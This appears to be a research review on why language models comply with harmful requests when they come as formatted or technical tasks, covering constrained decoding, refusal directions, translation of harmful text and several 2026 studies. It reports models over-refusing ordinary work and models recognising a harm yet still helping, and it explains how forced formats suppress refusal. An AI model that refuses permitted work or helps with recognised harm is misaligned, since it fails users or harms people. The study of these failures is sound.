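
| Answer | Model's probability | Probability after blocking "none" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1987 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60 |
| 1988 | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40 |

The database will contain a false year, with no sign that the model gave a 90% probability to there being no such year. The calculation would be the same if the model had given that 90% to a refusal and the format did not allow one.

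In the WMDP study, by contrast, no software prevented Llama from beginning with "I". The instruction alone made that word unlikely. In a system that uses both, the instruction could reduce the probability of refusal and the software could remove the rest. OpenAI's service, however, can return a refusal outside the schema.

Constrained decoding does not generally make models less accurate. Geng and colleagues found that it improved performance on ordinary tasks by up to 4%. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models tested produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. The benchmark also compared accuracy with and without schema enforcement in three models and found little difference, so most of the wrong values must have had other causes.

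*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, makes a more specific criticism: constraints help when they remove formatting errors without disrupting the model's work on the task, and hurt when they turn a visible failure into a valid but wrong answer. The kite festival is an example of the second. Without the constraint, "none" might have caused an error in the database software, but somebody would have noticed.

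A format therefore needs a field for declining. If the year field also accepted "none", that answer would keep its probability of 0.90. The same applies to multiple choice. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models questions with no valid option, on subjects such as arithmetic and medical decisions. Models trained to be helpful often picked an invalid option anyway. Base models, especially larger ones, were better at declining. In a parallel experiment, people also tended to follow the instruction.

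*When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found across 14 models that forced choice often weakened refusal of harmful requests, and that adding an option to refuse substantially reduced the problem in several of them. This is evidence against the coverage view, at least for those several models. Adding an option does not retrain a model, so a model that starts refusing when given the option must already have learned enough to refuse in that format. The models that improved less may have had gaps in their training as well. Adding the option is also limited as a remedy, since the person making a harmful request may be the one who designs the format.

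### One refusal direction or several

If the form of a task suppresses refusal, it helps to know whether refusal works the same way in every task. Maskey, Dras and Naseem examined this in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026). They calculated a direction for each task, separately for refusals of harmful requests and for over-refusals, then measured how much of each set of directions a single direction could capture.

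| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

A single direction described refusals of harmful requests fairly well in all three models. In Llama, it described over-refusals much less well, because the directions for over-refusal varied from task to task. The difference between the two kinds of refusal was small in Qwen and Gemma, so Maskey and colleagues consider the finding about over-refusal firmly established only for Llama.

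Llama's over-refusals also depended heavily on the task. It refused 18 of 49 harmless translation requests, but only 3 of 186 harmless requests to label each word's part of speech. The model's activations grouped mainly by task, and those for over-refused requests were close to those for answered requests of the same task.

The finding about harmful requests counts against a strong version of the form view, in which each task would need its own way of refusing. Llama seems to have a largely shared refusal mechanism that can operate in translation, rephrasing and other tasks. But the researchers calculated the direction from requests that the model did refuse, so their result describes successful refusals and helps little in explaining why refusal fails when a task demands a particular format.

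In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared 11 categories of requests that models should decline or tend to decline by mistake, including requests for help with crimes, questions with missing information and tasks beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled responses to incomplete questions.

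The two studies can both be right, because Maskey and colleagues changed the task while keeping the reason for refusing much the same, whereas Joad and colleagues changed the reason. Joad and colleagues also found that many kinds of refusal share a core of internal features, while other features are specific to a subject or style. They pushed each of three models along each of the 11 directions, and in 32 of the 33 combinations the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Strengthening the refusal signal in general would therefore be a crude way to make up for a format that weakens it.

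These results also limit the comparison between declining a harmful request and admitting that information is missing. Constrained decoding blocks both in the same way, because the software only checks whether a token is valid, but the two responses may rely on partly different features inside the model. A model that invents a year for a kite festival might still refuse to complete a harmful record, so evidence about invented values doesn't show whether it would refuse.

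The WMDP measurements have a related gap because Epifantsev and colleagues compared each question with only one refusal direction, taken from a general collection of harmful questions. If refusals of hazardous science questions rely partly on other features, this comparison could miss some of the refusal signal in multiple choice, where the cosine was low. The tuned lens is less affected because it tracks the word that begins the refusal, but it covers only the first token of the answer.

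### From one letter to a long record

A multiple-choice answer takes one token, while a record with 20 fields may take hundreds. The longer output gives the model more chances to decline, leave a value vague or recognize that the fields are harmful in combination. But each completed field may also make the model more likely to complete the next. The WMDP study can't show which effect is stronger.

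Picking a letter is also less work for the model, because the options supply all the text. The task is closer to labelling than to generating, although a correct choice can still reveal which option is true. Many harmful data requests ask the model to write the contents itself. A model might pick a letter almost automatically but refuse to write the same material at length, or not know enough to write it.

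Another limitation is the size of the models tested. Epifantsev and colleagues tested two models with 8 billion parameters, and the two studies of refusal directions each tested three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion. Arditi and colleagues found refusal directions in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but did not test whether a required format weakens them. The most capable models of late 2026 may behave differently, especially if they reason about a request before starting the visible answer.

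A better test would give a model the same requests in three forms: as open questions, as records with no way to decline, and as records with a field for declining. Researchers would run the records with and without constrained decoding and measure the refusal signal at each field. If the form suppresses refusal, the signal should weaken in the records with no way to decline, and refusals should return when the field is added, without retraining. If the model never learned to refuse in records, the extra field should make little difference. Outside researchers could run the full test only on models whose activations they can inspect. For closed models such as GPT-5.5, they could compare the answers but could not tell whether the refusal signal had weakened or the decoding software had blocked the refusal.

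## The view that much of this compliance is legitimate work

Some people need harmful text for their work. A model that refuses to label a threatening message can't help a moderator decide whether to remove it. The coverage view and the form view both treat compliance with a harmful technical request as a fault. On this third view, studies that count every such answer as a failure overstate the danger, and training models to refuse more often would hurt many of the people who work against abuse.

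The view is about whether the model should have complied, not why it did. A model might translate a threat for a police investigator only because its safety training never covered translation, but translating the threat would still be right.

### People who need harmful text

Moderators at an online platform decide which reported posts break the rules. To help them, developers build toxicity classifiers, programs that detect abusive language. A classifier learns from examples of both abusive and harmless text, which annotators have to read and label. Translators also work with harmful text, because investigators can't act on a threat they don't understand.

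HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, is a set of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech classifiers. Some are hateful and others only look hateful, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. A classifier that reacts to offensive words alone will flag that reply by mistake, and developers need test cases that contain offensive words to detect this error.

ToxiGen (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) is much larger, with about 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, some toxic and some harmless. It concentrates on prejudice expressed without slurs or swear words. The language model GPT-3 wrote the statements, so building the dataset involved generating new harmful text on a large scale.

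Simulation researchers have similar needs. Someone studying rumours needs false claims to spread through a simulated town, such as a story that the swimming pool is about to close. Someone modelling a flu season needs to know how many people each patient infects and how long the illness lasts. The flu model doesn't need instructions for growing a virus, but a chatbot that reacts to alarming words might still refuse to help.

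Safety researchers also ask models to work with harmful text. Chu and colleagues wanted to check whether their synthetic passages were a fair substitute for real ones, so they had uncensored models, which are trained to comply with any request, rewrite 200 harmful posts from the message board 4chan. An automatic classifier still marked 184 of the rewritten posts as harmful. This rewriting is close to polishing, one of the tasks in which they fault mainstream models for producing harmful output. The researchers had a good reason for their request, but nothing in the posts would have shown it.

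Labelling can fail in the same way. For *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort model responses into answers and refusals, then asked a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check 270 of them. Some of its judgements failed for safety reasons. The two models agreed on 95.2% of the rest, but that figure may overstate the method's reliability if the missing judgements concerned the most disturbing responses.

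### What developers' rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) supports part of the case. The October 2025 version divides disallowed or delicate content into three classes:

| Class | Examples | New content | Transforming supplied content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never | Never |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for dangerous activities, sensitive personal data | Never | In specific cases |
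| Sensitive | Erotica, gore | In suitable contexts, such as medical or historical ones | Allowed |

The rule on transformation is headed "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content", which makes helping the normal response. Zvi Mowshowitz summarised an earlier version similarly in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule probably still stands, because OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 update doesn't mention transformation, though it refers to a few other small changes.

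The rules are stricter when a model has to find or write the material. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gives an ordinary business reason for asking the model to compile a dataset of everyone who works at a company, with their email and home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI recommends that the model decline to provide the private details but suggest another way to approach the company about a partnership. It counts both a flat refusal and starting to collect the data as mistakes.

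In another example, a user asks for social media posts that would stir up anti-government feeling among young adults in Britain by playing on their money worries. The model should decline because the posts are designed to manipulate a particular group, though it may write political material for a broad audience. This distinction would affect some research on rumours and propaganda, since a researcher could get a persuasive speech for a simulated election but not messages aimed at one age group's fears.

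OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. For example, someone who types only "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of lawful insider trading rather than a lecture about crime. The same assumption should apply to a moderator who pastes in an abusive post without explaining why, at least when the task is to label or translate it.

When a model translates a harmful document, that doesn't necessarily show it was following a rule about supplied text. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models against a "constitution" of behavioural principles, and it reports significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do.

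### The case for stopping

Chu and colleagues argue that a model should behave like a conscientious professional, who would stop and report the problem after finding harmful material in an ordinary task. They cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also mention a man whom a US court convicted of providing material support to al-Qaeda, partly by translating extremist books and videos for a website.

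These examples make a persuasive case against a translator who helps extremists reach new readers. But people investigating such a case may need translations of the same books and videos. Whether the work is acceptable depends on who will use it and how, and the document given to a model often doesn't include that information.

In Chu and colleagues' March 2026 experiment, each model gave 12,213 responses, one for every pairing of the 1,357 harmful passages with the nine ordinary tasks. The table shows how many of the nine tasks, on average, led to harmful output for each passage:

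| Model | Average number of tasks with harmful output |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.035 |
| Qwen3 | 3.942 |
| Vicuna | 3.868 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.498 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.195 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.905 |
| Gemma | 1.061 |
| Llama 2 | 0.680 |
| Llama 3 | 0.178 |

The published figures for Llama 3 don't quite match. Its average rate across the nine tasks is 4.3%, which would mean about 0.39 harmful responses per passage, but the published figure is 0.178. Llama 3 has the lowest score with either figure.

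Whether a low harmful score is good depends on the user. Llama 3 would be the safest choice for a company worried about spreading abuse, but perhaps a poor one for a team that translates reported posts. Chu and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between safety and usefulness, but their evidence is weak because it comes from only three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, among which those with lower harmful scores also ranked lower in a public comparison of chatbots.

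The researchers also tested whether telling models to check the material before starting would change their behavior. They asked six older models to translate 94 hateful passages, and people judged the results. With the instruction, the share of harmful translations fell below 5% for five of the models and from 100% to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models' decisions to translate or refuse matched their own assessments of the passages in more than 93.5% of cases.

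This is some evidence against the view that compliance is legitimate, because a reminder to check the passages should have made less difference if the models had already considered them and judged the work acceptable. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models often completed the task without recognizing what the text was. But the reminder also changed the request, since a user who asks for a check presumably wants the model to act on the result. A moderator who knows that a post is hateful and wants it translated would not include that reminder.

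The test included only harmful passages, so it can't show how often checking would make a model refuse a harmless one. It would be useful to add harmless passages, such as the HateCheck replies that quote an insult in order to condemn it. The test also left out GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3, the newest models in the main experiment.

Chu and colleagues tested four filters that screen requests before they reach the model, three from Meta and one from OpenAI. All four stopped nearly everything in the simplest test. Under harder conditions, Meta's three were unreliable, and with one of them in place GPT-5.2 still produced harmful translations of 95.7% of the passages. With OpenAI's filter, the share never rose above 5.3% for any model. But even a perfect filter of this kind would block the moderator as well as the propagandist, because both submit the same text.

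### What a high rate for translation means

Translation led to harmful output more often than any other task, yet a translator adds very little to a text. Chu and colleagues' groundedness scores, which a small language model assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, confirm this. A high score means that the content of a harmful response came mostly from the supplied passage.

| Task | Harmful responses, average of nine models | Groundedness |
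|---|---|---|
| Translating | 51.2% | 4.9 |
| Summarising | 40.0% | 5.0 |
| Explaining with examples | 35.2% | 4.9 |
| Writing a story from the passage | 32.5% | 4.8 |
| Polishing | 31.9% | 4.9 |
| Extending | 26.8% | 4.8 |
| Advising how to spread the passage's ideas | 14.5% | 4.6 |
| Writing in the passage's style | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| Writing on the passage's topic | 7.1% | 3.2 |

The rate combines the chance that a model does the task with the chance that the finished work contains harmful text. Suppose a model accepts 60 of 100 requests to translate and 60 of 100 requests to write something new on the same topic. If 57 of the translations and 6 of the new pieces contain harmful text, the rates are 57% and 6%. The model accepted both tasks equally often, but an accurate translation keeps any harmful text that was in the original.

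The choice of judge strengthens this effect, because the same classifier selected the passages and scored the responses. It had already flagged every passage, so it would probably flag an accurate translation too. A translation could score as harmless if it was poor, or if the classifier was less sensitive in Chinese, the target language.

The rate measures how often harmful text appears in the output, not uplift. Advice on spreading a hateful message could help the message's author more than a translation into a language few of the intended readers speak, but the advice scored 14.5% and the translation 51.2%. Groundedness doesn't measure uplift either, because polishing can make propaganda more persuasive without changing its content. Chu and colleagues give the example of a text about ways to bully people, which could do harm in French-speaking communities once a model had translated it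 into French.

Passages of graphic violence drew harmful responses in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, the most of any category, and sexual content came second at 3.5. Both categories are close to the gore and erotica that OpenAI classes as sensitive and allows its models to transform. Chu and colleagues took their categories from OpenAI's policies, but some of the responses they count as failures may be ones that OpenAI wants.

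Another category is statements by people who say they are harming themselves or intend to. These statements led to harmful output in an average of 3.0 tasks. A crisis worker who receives such a message in an unfamiliar language needs a translation quickly, so refusing to provide one would be dangerous.

Chu and colleagues introduce their study with a much more alarming case, the translation of detailed instructions for building a nuclear bomb. But none of their ten categories is about weapons, and only the self-harm category is defined by instructions. Passages in the other categories may also contain instructions, since every passage began as an answer to a harmful question, but the results can't show how often these models would translate instructions for weapons.

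The synthetic passages are a smaller concern. On the 184 pairs of real and rewritten posts, the models behaved almost identically. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.27 harmful responses for the real posts and 3.20 for the rewritten ones. This suggests that having a model write the text made little difference. It doesn't show that the main dataset resembles what people actually paste into chatbots, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may differ in tone, length, context and intent. They advise caution about the absolute rates.

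### When refusing to translate is the mistake

Maskey and colleagues use nearly the opposite standard. They define over-refusal as refusing a harmless task, even when the text it is applied to is sensitive or harmful. One of their examples is a request for a French translation of a question about making a toxic gas at home. They count a refusal as an error because translation is an ordinary task.

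The difference affects how people judge a model. Llama-3-8B did best in Chu and colleagues' comparison because it produced so little harmful output. Its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B, is the main example of over-refusal in Maskey and colleagues' study. It wrongly refused more than a third of translation requests. It also refused 13 of 47 requests to label the sentiment of a text and 155 of 645 to pick out keywords, both common steps in building a classifier.

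Both standards can be right because questions and instructions provide different amounts of uplift. Suppose a bakery keeps its gingerbread recipe secret. Translating the question "How do they make it?" reveals nothing about the recipe, but translating the recipe lets people who read another language bake the gingerbread. A rule that treats both translations the same way would either block a harmless one or reveal the recipe to more people.

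Translating the recipe would also be excusable under Maskey and colleagues' broad definition, but their counts are less permissive. They class 18 translation refusals as over-refusals and 10 others as refusals of harmful requests. They also accept that a model may reasonably refuse open-ended tasks, such as continuing a passage, because the output could restate the harmful content. A translation restates all of it, so by that reasoning some refusals to translate are reasonable too.

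Chu and colleagues maintain that over-refusal can't occur in their experiment, because their passages are so severe that they shouldn't appear even in an educational setting. But they accept that refusing to explain a discriminatory term would be over-refusal if nobody was directing the term at a person. Their position is therefore less absolute than their scores suggest. The claim about educational settings still seems too strong, because a course for new moderators might well use passages of this kind.

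Uplift works best as a test for instructions, where the danger is that someone learns to do something. Hateful text mostly does harm by reaching the people it attacks or winning over new readers. A translated insult may do both on a public page, but it does neither in a moderator's queue. To judge these cases, a model would need to know where its output was going, and Chu and colleagues gave it only a passage and a task.

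### Explaining an insult

The same dispute arises when a user asks a model to explain a single offensive word. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (August 2026), Habib, Habib and colleagues tested five models on derogatory Bangla expressions that native speakers had collected and rated. In the basic test, a 21-year-old student says someone has called him one of these words and asks what it means. The researchers recorded whether the model understood the word and whether its response repeated it. They counted repetition as a failure of containment, their term for keeping offensive language out of the response.

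The models explained 89.1% of the Bangla expressions correctly, compared with 97.0% of the matching English ones, but they repeated the offensive word equally often, in 92.8% of their answers in each language. Habib and colleagues take this as evidence that safety training follows the surface form of words and not their harmful meaning.

The result looks less worrying from the student's side. He has just typed the word himself, so an explanation that names it adds only its meaning, which he asked for and may need in order to decide how to respond. Dictionaries print offensive words for the same reason.

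When the researchers asked for step-by-step explanations, correct answers in Bangla rose to 94.7% and repetition to 96.2%. They describe this as better understanding but less safety. But a fuller explanation often discusses a word's parts and origin, which is hard to do without writing the word, so a more thorough answer can score worse on safety.

In the most disputed test, the models had to discuss 501 expressions as experts in Bangla language and culture. They refused 6.6% of the time, explained 64.0% of the expressions correctly and repeated 85.5%. Habib and colleagues conclude that the expert role overrides refusal. But the test had no matching run without that role, so it can't show how much the role affected the results. Even if the role did reduce refusals, that would be appropriate, because asking for linguistic analysis is different from demanding abuse.

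The study does not favour refusal in general. In another test, models had to rate how offensive 100 expressions were. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b declined to rate 78 of them, which Habib and colleagues call over-refusal. They would presumably prefer a model that rates and explains offensive words without repeating them. This position is consistent and often practical, since a model can mask some letters or write "the word you were called". One example from Chu and colleagues masked the slurs in a passage while explaining that they were demeaning, and both the human annotators and the classifier marked it as harmless.

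The ratings show a more serious problem for moderators. On a scale of 1 to 5 for offensiveness, native speakers gave the expressions an average of 2.99 and the models gave them 3.88. The models rated some mild slang as extremely offensive, but gave an average of 3 to one graphic threat that people had rated 5. A moderation team that relied on these labels would remove harmless banter and might leave the threat in place. The team would benefit from more accurate labels, which more refusals would not provide.

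Habib and colleagues also found that the models repeated one Bangla racial insult every time but its English equivalent only 60% of the time. If leaving out the word is right in English, the models should do the same for Bangla speakers. This criticism holds whether or not repeating a word in an explanation counts as harm.

### When the model supplies the harm

Another part of the Bangla study gives firmer evidence of failure. The researchers set up 3,110 debates between pairs of models, each starting from one derogatory expression. In only 0.68% of the debates, a model introduced offensive terms that no user had supplied or asked the meaning of, producing 57 new ones in all.

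The argument that compliance is legitimate work is also weaker when someone asks a model to write the harmful text. ToxiGen shows that such requests can serve a good purpose, but the output would be just as useful to someone who wanted to post it. A stated purpose isn't enough to tell these users apart, because anyone can claim to be building a classifier. Companies could give more freedom to professionals whose identity they have checked, but none of the models in these studies had information about a user's verified identity.

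What the model writes matters more than the setting it is written for. Invented complaints about a late parcel, or a false rumour about a swimming pool, would do little damage outside the dataset or simulation. Working instructions for a weapon would be dangerous wherever they appeared, and OpenAI makes no exception for research when a model writes them from its own knowledge. Abusive posts written to train a classifier fall between these cases. Nobody would learn a dangerous skill from them, but a model can produce thousands, and they could cause distress if they spread beyond the research team.

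The legitimate share of compliance in technical tasks is unknown. Chu and colleagues tested whether models would process harmful text, not how often real users ask for it or why. Their figures can't be used to estimate what share of such requests comes from moderators, translators and researchers. Neither can the over-refusal counts, because they also come from prompts that researchers assembled. An estimate would need records of real use, which AI companies hold.

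## How much technical wording changes what models agree to do

A technical request for harmful material usually differs from a blunt one in more than its wording. It may also concern a different subject and set a different task. To measure the effect of wording, researchers have to keep the subject and task the same.

Bugaud (June 2026) claims in *Unpredictable Safety* that describing a harmful act as an engineering problem can override a model's safety training. The study gives good evidence that models treat some harmful subjects much more leniently than others, but its evidence about wording is much weaker.

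### Seven subjects and five open models

Bugaud wrote 20 scenarios for each of seven subjects, with two versions of each scenario. The analytical version asked the model to identify a harm and recommend protections, as an auditor might. The operational version asked for help causing the harm. Five models answered each version three times, producing 4,200 responses.

The models were Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (32 billion), DeepSeek R1 (32 billion), Gemma 3 (27 billion) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion). Bugaud ran compressed copies without the standing instructions a company would normally add. Gemma 3 also served as the judge, scoring the harmful guidance in each response from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more on an operational request counted as compliance.

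| Subject | Compliance | Strong refusal | Named the harm and still helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 91.3% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 80.3% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 76.3% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 85.3% | 14% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 46.3% | 39% |
| Science fraud | 69.7% | 43.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance design | 85.7% | 20.0% | 79% |

The 71-point range is far larger than the statistical uncertainty in any of the compliance rates. The rates depend on which of the judge's scores count as compliance. If only scores of 4 or 5 count, compliance falls to 56.7% for surveillance, 21.7% for science fraud and 1.7% for trafficking.

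For most subjects, the compliance and strong refusal rates add up to more than 100%. If both rates cover the same responses, the judge must have scored at least 13% of the science fraud responses as both a strong refusal and substantive help. In some of those responses, the model may have declined and then given the advice anyway, or the judge may have scored inconsistently.

Compliance also varied between models. Llama 3.3 complied with 16.0% of the operational requests on average, and Mistral Nemo with 57.4%. A single model's compliance could vary just as much between subjects. Mistral Nemo supplied a surveillance design in every trial but helped with trafficking in 26.7% of trials. Llama 3.3 complied with 51.7% of the surveillance requests and none of the environmental crime requests.

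To compare these influences, Bugaud divided up the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around their average:

| Source of the differences | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Subject | 35.6% |
| Scenario within a subject | 26.3% |
| Particular pairings of model and scenario | 23.5% |
| Model | 14.6% |

Subject therefore mattered more than twice as much as the choice of model. That ratio applies only to these seven subjects, which Bugaud chose partly because they differ in how fully the law covers them. More similar subjects would probably have accounted for a smaller share. The experiment did not vary wording separately, so wording has no row of its own, and any effect it had is included in the other rows.

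### The same scenarios in closed products

Bugaud also ran the 140 scenarios on five closed models through the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. None of the models complied with any request about trafficking, corruption or elections. The table shows compliance in the other four subjects and the average across all seven.

| Model | Science fraud | Surveillance | Labour | Environment | Average of all seven |
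|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 18.3% | 0.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Models again complied most often with requests about science fraud and surveillance, averaging 16.4% and 9.4%. Bugaud overstates the similarity in calling this pattern identical in shape to the one in the open models, since the two GPT models account for nearly nine-tenths of the compliance in those subjects, and GPT-5.2 helped with environmental crime more often than with surveillance. The GPT-5.2 figures are the least certain, because content filters rejected many of its prompts and left as few as four scenario pairs in a subject.

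These rates reflect Copilot's own instructions and filters as well as the model inside it. A programming assistant may also refuse a request about bribery because it has nothing to do with code. For 22 prompts, Copilot returned an empty answer three times in a row, which Bugaud counted as refusal. An empty answer gives no harmful help, but it does not show that the model declined.

### Naming a harm and helping anyway

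The last column of the first table shows the rate of what Bugaud calls hypocrisy. A model-scenario pair counts as hypocrisy if the model clearly identified the harm in the analytical version but gave substantive help in the operational one. The rate ranged from 4% for trafficking to 79% for surveillance.

Much of this range follows from how often models comply, because a model can only count as hypocritical if it helps. The rate therefore has to be low on subjects where models rarely help. The analytical version also told the model there was a harm to identify. A model that can describe the harm when told to look for it may not notice it while designing a system.

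Claude Opus 4.7, one of the closed products, gave responses that the judge scored as harmful guidance to 16.7% of the analytical requests and only 0.2% of the operational ones. Bugaud interprets this as recognising the harm and refusing to carry it out. Bugaud also says that the closed products strongly show the same gap as the open models, but these figures show the opposite gap, because the open models recognised the harm and carried it out anyway.

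Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, found a similar gap using two more closely matched questions. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on requests for help with scientific misconduct. In one chat they asked whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct, and in another they made the request. When the misconduct was least explicit, the models recognised 91% of the requests as misconduct but refused only about a third.

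The gap varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 5.9% of the misconduct requests it had recognised, and GPT-4o with 72.5%. The 91% figure also slightly overstates how well the models identify misconduct, because they called about a quarter of the legitimate requests misconduct too.

### Whether the wording caused the compliance

After collecting the results, Bugaud coded the wording of the 140 operational requests. Engineering language appeared in 47% of them, efficiency language in 24%, and a claim that the act was standard practice in 18%. The user claimed a role, such as manager or official, in 81%. Requests about surveillance and science fraud tended to combine engineering language with a claimed role. In the four least permissive subjects, most requests included only a claimed role and named the crime in plain legal terms.

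This pattern could mean that technical wording causes compliance, but the requests also differed in subject and legal status. The same four subjects have dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies in the United States, while Bugaud classes surveillance and science fraud as lacking them. Models may have learned to refuse trafficking requests, however worded, because trafficking is a notorious crime.

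One person coded all the requests, already knowing which subjects had the highest compliance, so there is no check on whether someone else would have sorted them the same way. Claimed roles are a poor explanation for the differences between subjects, since they were common in subjects with high compliance and in those with low compliance.

In the labour scenarios, compliance was 0% for exploiting migrants and 84.4% for monitoring workers. Bugaud attributes the difference mainly to technical framing and considers it an especially clear example of that effect. But the two acts also have different victims and fall under different laws. The simpler explanation is that these models are lenient about workplace monitoring, since compliance with it also reached 93.3% in the separate surveillance scenarios.

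The comparison between analytical and operational requests doesn't isolate the effect of wording either. Finding a harm as an auditor and causing it as a manager are different tasks, and a model should respond differently to them. The experiment didn't include the same harmful request in both plain words and engineering language. Bugaud acknowledges this and calls a test that removes each kind of wording separately "the natural next test".

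The operational requests used engineering language but openly asked for help in committing the harm, including how to avoid detection. Anyone reading them could have seen their purpose, although Bugaud worries that the change in behaviour gives deployers no outward signal. If the wording did have an effect, it did so without hiding the harmful aim.

The results are somewhat uncertain because Gemma 3 scored all five models' answers, including its own, and no person checked its scores. Llama 3.3 rescored 140 responses from the other models, and its judgments about compliance matched Gemma's in 94.9% of cases. This makes careless scoring less likely, but both models could make the same mistakes about what counts as harmful surveillance advice.

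### Framing and content in a milder harm

Combining every framing with every piece of content separates the effects of the two more cleanly. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) did this for a fairly mild harm, the use of rhetorical fallacies. Each request was for a reply that dodges a claim, for example by attacking the person who made it or changing the subject.

Kanke used 80 claims, ranging from the fact that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup to the falsehood that the Earth is flat. Fifteen request templates covered three fallacies and seven framings. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 answered each combination of claim and template five times, giving 23,990 usable responses. Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, scored the responses without seeing the request or knowing which model had answered.

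DeepSeek and Grok almost never refused, so the table gives separate figures only for Claude and GPT. The last column shows the average of the published rates for all four models.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 refused | GPT-5.5 refused | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6% | 32.8% | 17.6% |
| For a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 46.3% |
| As a teaching example | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
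| Stated aim of manipulating someone | 66.2% | 99.9% | 41.8% |
| Model chooses the fallacy | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| No fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% | 17.6% |
| No fallacy named, for a political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% | 40.7% |

Across the 80 claims, the average refusal rate varied only from 19.3% to 30.3%. Kanke contrasts this 11-point range with differences of nearly 100 points between framings. This is a little unfair, because the larger figure comes from GPT-5.5 alone, while the smaller one is an average that includes two models that hardly ever refuse. Across all four models, the framings differ by about 46 points, still roughly four times the range for the claims.

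But the claims were not the harmful part of these requests. Dodging a claim about football is about as harmful as dodging one about geography, so there is no obvious reason for refusal to change much between them. Bugaud's subjects differed greatly in the harm they involved, so both studies can be right that content mattered a lot in Bugaud's tests and little in the other study's.

The kind of fallacy requested is closer to the harm itself, and changing it within a single framing could shift a model's refusal rate by more than 80 percentage points. Claude and GPT were especially likely to refuse a plain request for a personal attack. The comparison between fallacies is imperfect, because only the requests for personal attacks had to name an opponent, a fictional man called Jordan Ivanov.

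Kanke admits that the framings also changed several things at once, including the user's stated aim, the model's role and the form of the answer. None was a technical framing like those in Bugaud's requests. The results show that how a person presents a request can greatly affect whether a model refuses it, but not that engineering language has this effect.

Some of the differences look like good judgement. When asked for a teaching example, the models nearly always complied, but they named the fallacy in 89.2% to 99.1% of their responses. A labelled example helps a student recognise manipulation and would be awkward to use against an opponent. Kanke counts labelled and unlabelled responses separately, whereas a simple compliance rate would combine them.

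### What a controlled test needs

The film website can illustrate a better experiment, using invented numbers. The website's developers write 100 plain requests, each for the ending of a different film, then rewrite each one in technical language without changing anything else. The model gives away 10 endings in response to the plain requests and 30 in response to the technical ones. Because both figures come from the same 100 films, the difference of 20 percentage points is the effect of the wording.

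Suppose instead that the plain requests were about thrillers and the technical ones were about nature documentaries. The model might give away 10 endings in the first set and 30 in the second, but we couldn't attribute the difference to wording, because the model might be less careful about documentaries. Bugaud's comparison between subjects has the same problem.

With matched requests, the developers can also check each film separately:

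| Invented results for 100 films | Technical: ending revealed | Technical: ending withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: ending revealed | 8 | 2 |
| Plain: ending withheld | 22 | 68 |

The first row adds up to the 10 endings revealed when the request used plain wording, and the first column to the 30 revealed when it used technical wording. Only the 24 films whose results changed are evidence about the effect of wording. If wording made no difference, those films should split about evenly between the two directions. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 2 would then happen by chance about once in 28,000 experiments. This calculation is McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results.

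The developers also need to count incompetent answers separately from refusals. Technical requests can be harder, so the model may try to answer more of them but fail more often:

| Invented results | Plain wording | Technical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed the ending | 10 | 30 |
| Tried and failed | 5 | 30 |
| Refused | 85 | 40 |

Refusals fell from 85 to 40, but if the developers counted every failed attempt as a refusal, the drop would seem to be only from 90 to 70. The model was willing to try 60 of the technical requests, and a more capable model that was equally willing might reveal all 60 endings.

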